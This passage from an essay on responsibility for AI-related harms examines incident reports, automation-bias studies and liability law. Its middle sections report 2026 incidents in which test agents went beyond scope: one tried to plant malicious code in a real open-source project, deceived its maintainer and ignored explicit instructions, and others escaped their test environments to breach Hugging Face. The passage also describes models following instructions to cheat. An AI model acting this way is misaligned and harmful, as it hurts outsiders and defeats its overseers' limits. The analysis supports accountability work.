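The most useful findings for organisations concern which remedies worked. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though results varied across models. Combining a safety lead with a written statement of what the system had to achieve worked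 most reliably.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and chose the sepsis task because earlier research had already found a gap there. People may also respond differently than software does when told that they are all responsible. Still, the result is consistent with the case for a single risk owner with real authority. But the result doesn't make the safety lead morally responsible for a missed case of sepsis. The people who set up the team would have to answer for the missed case, and for any failure to appoint a lead.

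### The AI Security Institute's test

Two incidents in July 2026 show how hard it can be to divide responsibility when AI agents act outside their intended limits. In one, the tester and the developer were different organisations.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do. It gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

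AISI set the conditions. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. No one monitored the runs with a purpose-built system.

AISI accepts much of this. It says its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, which makes their absence here harder to excuse.

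Anthropic had trained the model. In August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) pointed out that the model "had been deliberately given internet access", whereas in three other incidents Claude models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. This was a fair point about who controlled the test, but it did not explain the model's conduct. In October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examined that conduct and acknowledged that the model had gone beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

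AISI's researchers then replayed the attack in a simulation to find out how much the model's training had contributed. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run they observed, yet when they asked it directly, it increasingly said that an attack would harm a real person. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause harm.

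When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 did so in only 3 of 25 runs. This result counts against both organisations. A plain instruction might well have prevented the attack, and AISI never gave one. But an agent that disobeys 12% of the time has not learned to respect limits, and training it to do so was Anthropic's job. (These figures come from simulations, and a model that suspects it is in one may behave differently.)

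Responsibility based on control and the capacity to prevent the attack falls mainly on AISI, because network controls would have worked whatever the model did. AISI (2026) now largely agrees that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Responsibility based on benefit falls on the public and on the developers, who learn from such tests. The maintainer had no role in the test and got nothing from it, but still performed its last safety check. AISI and Anthropic were lucky that the maintainer did it well, and they deserve no credit for it.

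### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the other incident, one company made nearly all the decisions. OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking abilities when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face at first knew only that an autonomous agent had broken in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then attributed the break-in to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

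OpenAI built the models. For a test that was supposed to run in isolation, it also made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests, according to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, adds that an internal research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI was therefore the developer, deployer and operator, and had no customer or outside tester to share these decisions with.

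OpenAI is more responsible for the incident because it had warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account in its technical report, the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. After such signs, a careful company would have guarded against another escape. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also concludes that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

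OpenAI's plan includes stronger security for its research systems, monitoring of its models' reasoning and a more centralised process for responding to incidents. A centralised process would help if the people who see a warning can't stop the test themselves. Its inclusion suggests, but doesn't prove, that dividing responsibility among many people at the company was part of the problem.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows a victim also taking responsibility. The company apologised to its users, replaced the stolen credentials, reported the incident to the police and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face owed its users good security and had to answer for the weaknesses in it. This does not reduce what OpenAI owes Hugging Face, however the law eventually treats liability for such incidents.

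### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that some groups of people and AI agents make it mathematically impossible to divide responsibility properly. (Their "horizon" is a level of autonomy, unlike the limit on visibility that Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe.) They require a division to meet four conditions:

1. Only those who causally affected an outcome bear any responsibility for it.
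2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee that type of outcome, given what they did and knew.
3. At least one share is more than trivial.
4. The shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent, such as a doctor who corrects a diagnostic system that then adapts to the corrections. The number of participants in the smallest such loop is k. Each AI agent has one score for how much it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and another for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. L is the lowest product of these two scores for any agent.

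Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that, for outcomes that arise from the loop itself, nobody in it can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − L. By the second condition, nobody's share can exceed 1 − L either, so the shares add up to at most k(1 − L). They can reach 1 only if

k(1 − L) ≥ 1, which means L ≤ 1 − 1/k.

For a loop of three, the limit is about 0.667. L is 0.175 in the paper's hospital example and 0.621 in its financial trading example, which is close to the limit. If the trading agents became more autonomous and L rose to 0.7, each share could be at most 0.3. The three shares would then add up to at most 0.9, leaving a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. Audits could not fix this unless they also made the agents less autonomous. The problem doesn't arise without a feedback loop.

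The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor wants and its own policy, that the loop settles into one stable pattern, and that influence over an outcome goes together with the ability to foresee it. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups. They acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

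There are several reasons to doubt that it does. Suppose two drivers run red lights at the same crossing, each foreseeing a 5% chance of a crash, and they collide. The second condition limits each driver's share to 5%, so 90% of the responsibility for the crash belongs to nobody, even though no AI or feedback loop is involved. The paper avoids this result below its threshold only by assuming that the participants' chances of foreseeing an outcome always add up to at least 1. Most people would say that foreseeing a small chance of serious harm is enough to make someone responsible for it.

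The theorem also leaves out the people who matter most, those who decide how the loop works, because the model takes its workings as given. If the city's system retrains every night on its caseworkers' decisions, the loop consists of the system and the caseworkers. The official who made the rule about stopping payments and the firm that designed the retraining are outside the loop, so they get no share of the responsibility arising from it. Likewise, if we treated the AISI incident as a loop between the agent and the maintainer, the staff who switched on internet access would bear no responsibility.

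Some of the responsibility goes to software rather than to people. In the hospital example, the loop contains one doctor and two AI agents. The doctor can bear at most 82.5% of the responsibility, so the agents must bear at least 17.5%, even though the paper counts this as a case in which responsibility can be properly divided. A patient's family could not get an explanation or any money from the agents for their share.

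The limit is also easier to meet in loops with more participants. It rises to 0.9 with ten participants, so adding seven people to the three-member trading loop could remove the missing tenth. Thompson describes the opposite problem, in which involving more people makes responsibility harder to assign.

Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. It also depends on treating responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide, but several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm.

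## Operators, human oversight and misplaced blame

When several people are responsible for a harm, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, while the technology's reputation stays intact. This may be deliberate or accidental.

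One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. It soon met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct way to recover from a stall, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

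American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. The pilots did make mistakes, but two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus planes and had little practice flying by hand. Airbus also knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. The Therac-25 overdoses became public more slowly, after months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned.

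### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The federal National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

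| Seconds before impact | The system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
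| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | About to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took over | Began to steer |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been. It kept reclassifying Herzberg, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

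Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Assuming perfect sensors, its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 miles per hour. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.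 Uber told investigators that its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, which had been the second operator's job, and needing only one operator per car let Uber put more cars on the road. Uber also had a camera facing each driver but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the others. Managers should have recognized from so many violations in so few checks that the problem was wider. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

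Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. Her video-service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone. Her last glance down lasted five seconds, during which the car travelled about 100 metres. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

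The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to keep them alert as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking drugs. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame, so these findings do not rank the parties by blame. It addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations.

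### The prosecution

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which would normally have decided whether to prosecute, had worked with Uber before, so it sent the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She sent the case back and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

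Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

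Porter and colleagues consider Vasquez negligent, but cite the case as an example of misallocated liability because she alone bore criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. She fits Elish's definition only partly, because she could have watched the road, which would probably have saved Herzberg's life. She deserved blame, but the people at Uber who removed the second driver and rarely checked on the remaining one deserved some too, whether or not they had committed a crime.

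### Having the duty without the power

Vasquez's distraction was also predictable. The NTSB calls it a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less carefully because it usually works. People get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so improving a system's reliability can weaken human oversight of it. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. A company that asks someone to watch for a rare event, alone and at night, should expect their attention to drift.

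Even attentive operators can have automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Some also have too little time to react. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many Tesla crashes, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact. A driver cannot do much in that time. In 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla part of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash.

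Lawton and colleagues write mainly about doctors as "liability sinks", people who absorb legal liability for a system's errors. In their example, an AI system recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The doctor may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups. If she disagrees with the recommendation, she must either accept it or rely on her own judgement, without knowing how the system reached it. Official guidance in England says that a professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

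The doctor is also the easiest person to sue, because the patient doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. Her employer will usually pay, but only after she is found to be at fault. Doctors involved in an error can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress, and Lawton and colleagues think this may be worse with AI if nobody can learn from the mistake. They prefer systems that predict the results of each treatment and leave the recommendation to the doctor and patient. The doctor could then reason from those predictions, and it would be fairer to hold her responsible for her decision.

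Rejecting the machine's advice is also risky. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, warns that doctors could be accused of negligence for rejecting good AI advice as well as for following bad advice, according to Mondaq. The city's caseworker has a similar problem if her manager counts the flags she dismisses but not the ones she wrongly confirms. Agreeing with the system is then safer for her, even though nobody has ordered her to do so.

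### Whether overseers catch errors

The radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped, but even experts were wrong more often than right once the system had misled them. (In the hotel-review experiment, by contrast, people trusted an accurate system too little.)

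Human overseers seem poor at stopping AI systems from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Alexandre Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

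In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose three of five job candidates, with AI recommendations that the researchers had made racially biased to different degrees. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. The participants were recruited online and had no real vacancy to fill, and an employer who has to work with the new colleague might choose more carefully. Still, someone who sees a handful of applicants cannot easily detect a pattern that appears only across hundreds, and neither can the city's caseworker, who sees one file at a time.

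### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Requiring human oversight may do harm if overseers often fail. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight. The policies assume that people can spot and correct a system's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence shows they mostly can't. The requirement then gives officials a reason to adopt a system they might otherwise have rejected, because a person will supposedly catch its errors. It also shifts blame to that person when errors get through.

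Having a caseworker confirm every flag is reassuring only if someone has measured how many wrong flags caseworkers dismiss. Without that figure, the check could reassure a city councillor who worries that 35% of the flags are wrong, but without good reason.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. An imperfect check is often better than none, since a caseworker who catches a tenth of the 980 wrong flags saves 98 people from losing their rent money. That is a reason to keep the caseworker, but it doesn't show that her presence makes the system safe enough to use. The EU AI Act goes some way towards Green's position by requiring designers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though people who are aware of a bias can't necessarily resist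 it.

### Whom people blame

Early research on self-driving cars supported Elish's worry. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical deaths involving cars in which a human and a machine shared control. Participants put more blame on whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues suggested that the public might therefore underreact to faults in cars that still have a human driver, which could weaken the pressure on manufacturers to fix them.

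Later studies have had mixed results. Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) found that people blamed drivers of partially automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided, while recognising that the automation had made it harder to respond. By contrast, Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that people blamed the automation more than the human driver for a similar crash. So people don't always blame the human, and how they divide the blame seems to depend on what they are told about each party's mistake.

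Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this more directly for medicine in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient.

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
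|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how rarely it misses one | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and jurors learned how often its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Using AI made radiologists look worse to jurors when they had overruled a correct warning, but did not significantly protect them when the AI had made the same mistake. That gives a cautious radiologist a reason to follow every alarm, even though doing so leads to unnecessary scans and biopsies. In the brain-bleed case, telling jurors about the system's error rates reduced the share who sided with the patient by 24 percentage points when the AI had found the bleed and by 16 when the AI had missed it. The reductions in the lung-cancer case were smaller and could have been due to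 chance.

These experiments can predict whom people will blame and show which facts change their minds, but they can't establish who is responsible. If 73% of jurors blame a radiologist, that doesn't mean there is a 73% chance she deserves it. Participants also read a short story with settled facts, whereas people still disagree about which phone Vasquez was looking at, and a real jury would hear witnesses and deliberate.

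The jurors who changed their view after learning the error rates were probably right to do so, because it is more reasonable for a radiologist to ignore a system that raises many false alarms than one that is nearly always right. It is harder to defend blaming a driver for a crash she had no chance to prevent. The city could apply the same lesson by publishing its error rates before anyone decides whether to discipline a caseworker.

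### Delegating dishonesty

Operators sometimes act on vague goals set by people further from the result, and that distance may make it easier for those people to behave badly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting and no more than 16% when they only had to set it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

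By setting a goal, people could profit from a lie without telling it themselves or explicitly asking for it. Human agents and AI language models were also given instructions to cheat, and the models were far more likely to follow them. Safeguards reduced cheating, especially when they explicitly banned it in that particular task, but did not stop it entirely.

The sums at stake were small, and few managers think of a savings target as encouraging people to cheat. But the experiments suggest looking at who set the goal as well as who carried it out. If the head of the benefits office tells an AI agent to "maximise recovered payments" and it cuts off honest claimants, the head can't escape blame just because the instruction didn't mention them.

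### When operators deserve the blame

Sometimes the operator is at fault. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One had done the research, and the other had signed the brief without checking it. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate. He also faulted them for standing by the invented cases after the other side and the court had questioned them.

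Many others have since made the same mistake. By November 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which someone relied on material invented by AI, though many of them were representing themselves. Some penalties have been heavier. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from court decisions were fabricated.

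These lawyers are not moral crumple zones, because they chose the tool, they could look up a citation in minutes, and nobody could make them file a brief they hadn't read. Clients and judges rely on a lawyer's signature as assurance that a competent person has checked the work, and it would offer little assurance if lawyers could blame the software. A developer that markets its product as reliable for legal research may share the blame for invented cases, but this doesn't reduce the lawyer's duty to check.

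### Fair blame and the two-minute caseworker

The lawyers had both the duty to check and the power to do so. More generally, it seems fair to blame an operator for a bad outcome if she meets three conditions:

1. She had enough information to see that something might be wrong.
2. She had the time and authority to do something about it.
3. She did less than a reasonable person would have done in her position.

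Vasquez had the time and authority to brake, but she missed the information because she wasn't looking. The caseworker with two minutes per flag usually can't do what her role requires.

The two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, help to identify who else should answer. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. A person in the road is about as strong a reason to brake as there is, but Uber had designed its car to wait before braking. Adding a human to a process does not by itself make it respond to the evidence. At city hall, if the payslip that clears the claimant is on page 12 of her file and the caseworker has time to read only three pages, her payments will stop anyway.

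Tracing requires someone who understands the system. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) adds that the same person must also have decisive control. In Tempe, Uber's engineers understood why the car would not brake, but only Vasquez could make it brake in the final second. Likewise, the caseworker controls the "confirm" button, but it is the firm's tester who knows that late filing produces false flags. The city could give caseworkers both understanding and control by telling them about late filing and letting them hold a payment decision until they have spoken to the employer.

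That would take more time, but it is feasible. Twenty minutes for each of the 2,780 flags comes to about 927 hours a year, roughly half of one full-time job. The city could also test the review by adding some files to the queue that it knows are honest. If caseworkers confirm 19 of 20 such flags, the city knows that the review catches 5% of errors, and a manager who keeps relying on it can no longer claim to be unaware that it misses the rest.

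The two-minute limit doesn't always excuse the caseworker. If the first page of the file shows that the employer filed late, and she confirms the flag without opening the file, she is to blame, because two minutes were enough to read that page. She is also to blame if she notices that most of the flags she has time to check are wrong and tells nobody. If she tells her manager, and the manager keeps the limit and threatens to discipline anyone who falls behind, the manager bears most of the blame for the next wrongful suspension.

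## Legal liability for harm done by AI

The manager who kept the two-minute limit may deserve most of the blame for the next wrongful suspension, but the claimant probably can't make him pay for it. Legal liability depends only partly on blame. A company can owe compensation for a harm that nobody could have prevented, and even a very careless company owes none if, by luck, no one gets hurt.

### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

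Negligence is the closest of the main liability rules to moral blame, because the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. But courts measure care by an objective standard. In the 1971 English case *Nettleship v Weston*, the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, even though she was doing her best. By the same reasoning, a city could not use inexperience as an excuse for running a fraud-detection system badly.

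The most important form of strict liability for AI is strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, no matter how carefully the product was made. The table compares both rules with vicarious liability, under which the city may have to pay for its caseworker's negligence.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | Who pays | How it differs from blame |
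|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, and harm that resulted from it | The careless party | People who did their honest best can still fall below the standard |
| Strict product liability | A defect, and harm that resulted from it | The manufacturer | A careful manufacturer pays too |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong by an employee in the course of the job | The employer | The employer may have done nothing wrong |

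*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) traces liability to three grounds: what someone did wrong, what they could have prevented, and what they gained. The last two are reasons to make a party pay even if it is blameless.

Vicarious liability fits AI badly. If the city replaces a careless caseworker with an AI agent that makes the same mistakes, the city has no employee's wrong to answer for, because software is not a legal person and can't commit a wrong. The claimant would have to show that someone at city hall was careless in choosing or supervising the agent. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks that letting companies escape liability this way would reward them for replacing people with machines. He wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. One way would be to make the deployer pay if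 a careful person doing the same job would not have made the same mistake.

### Who pays for the harm that remains

Suppose a firm's delivery robots sometimes injure pedestrians, causing an expected $10 million in harm a year. A better sensor would cost the firm $2 million a year and reduce the expected harm to $4 million.

In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The sensor costs $2 million and prevents $6 million of harm, so a firm that skips it is negligent. If every victim sues and courts make no mistakes, the annual costs are as follows.

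| | Firm pays | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no sensor | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Negligence, with sensor | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Strict liability, no sensor | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Strict liability, with sensor | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |

The firm saves money by fitting the sensor under either rule, so strict liability doesn't make it any more careful in this example. But strict liability does change who bears the remaining $4 million. Under negligence the careful firm pays none of it, so a pedestrian with a broken leg has to cover her own losses, whereas under strict liability the firm pays her.

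The lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the same problem for AI agents in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. If reasonable care can't eliminate the risk they pose to outsiders, negligence may not be an adequate framework for the harm they do.

### Incentives, innovation and insurance

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out that strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people engage in. Suppose the firm earns $5 million a year from its robots before paying for the sensor or any injuries, and nobody else benefits from them. Under negligence, it pays only for the sensor, makes $3 million and keeps using the robots, even though the sensor and injuries together cost $6 million. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 million, so it would have to withdraw the robots or make them safer.

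That is a good result only if the firm's earnings reflect everything the robots are worth. If customers gain a further $3 million from quicker deliveries, the robots are worth $8 million and cost $6 million, but under strict liability the firm still loses $1 million. Unless it can raise its prices enough to cover the loss, it will withdraw the robots even though they are worth more than they cost. This is the best version of the argument that liability discourages innovation, and is most persuasive for products that benefit many people who don't pay for them, such as a system that detects epidemics early.

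Strict liability has another advantage when courts can't tell how much care was reasonable. Suppose $1 million of extra testing would reduce harm from $4 million to $1 million, but no judge would think to require the tests. Under negligence, the firm would gain nothing by paying for them. Under strict liability, it would save $3 million in compensation. This seems especially relevant to AI, because a developer usually knows far more than a court about which tests might find a fault. But a firm that has to pay for all the harm its product causes may abandon the product if nobody yet knows how to test it.

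Insurance strengthens the case for strict liability, because the firm can insure against the $4 million and include the premium in its prices, while few pedestrians would think to insure themselves against injury by robots. An insurer also has a reason to demand evidence of safety before it sets the premium.

But rare disasters are harder to insure. Suppose the $10 million represents a 2.5% chance of a $400 million accident, and the sensor reduces that chance to 1%. An uninsured firm with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected liability without the sensor is $1.25 million, which is less than the sensor costs. It will therefore skip the sensor under either rule. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the premium fell when the firm fitted the sensor. But insurers may be unwilling to sell it when they have little experience of a technology and one fault could produce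 thousands of claims on the same day. In that case, requiring insurance would in effect ban the technology.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen a form of strict liability for defective products, including software. The new rules cover products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under a 1985 directive.

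Suppose an app calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. After an update, it recommends far too much to one user, who ends up in hospital. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats the app as a product, even if it runs in the cloud. The directive doesn't cover information, such as the wrong dose in an e-book, or free open-source software that a volunteer shared. The company that makes the app can't defend itself by showing that the fault arose after the app went on sale, because it remains liable for updates within its control. It also can't exclude its liability in the terms of use.

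A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, instructions and foreseeable use, and any ability it has to keep learning. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes people make when they lose concentration. A company can't make a dangerous product safe in law just by listing every possible side effect. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

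The user has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. This would be very hard if the company held all the evidence, so the directive helps her in two ways. First, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the update, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present it in a form she can understand.

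The second is a set of presumptions, which the company can rebut. A court must presume that the app was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence,
- the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or
- the injury came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the app was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. English criminal courts did roughly the reverse when they required the subpostmasters to find evidence against a computer system that the other side controlled.

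The directive's preamble also contains an answer to Matthias. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This settles only who should pay, and Matthias was concerned with responsibility in general, but compensation is a good part of the problem for an injured person.

The manufacturer pays only if the product is defective, so the rules are less strict than they first appear. If the delivery robots were as safe as the public is entitled to expect, their victims would still bear the remaining $4 million. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. A developer might use it for a strange error that no known test would have found. That defence is hard to reconcile with the preamble's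 statement about unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to decide how far that statement limits the defence.

The larger limitation is that the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It mostly excludes damage to property or data used for work, and companies can't claim at all. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and pure economic loss (losing money without any injury or damage to property) do not by themselves give anyone a claim.

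The benefit claimant's missing rent is a pure economic loss. If the suspension made her ill, she could claim for the illness, but she would have to argue that a program for scoring forms was *unsafe*, a term that doesn't suit such software well. English courts are also generally reluctant to award damages for pure economic loss in negligence. Her best way to recover the money is still to challenge the city's decision.

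### "Users can check"

Companies have tried several ways of passing responsibility to someone else. One is to argue that users know AI makes mistakes and can check its answers.

In January 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, described a German publishing house as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies that lured people into unwanted subscriptions. The first source they cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter, email and Google's online form, but a similar summary was still appearing eight days after the letter.

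On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. Under German case law, that would make it liable only after someone had told it of an obvious violation. The court rejected this argument because the summaries were Google's own content.

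PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the grounds for the ruling. The summaries had their own wording and structure. They contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. And if Google were not responsible for those claims, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because no other website had made them.

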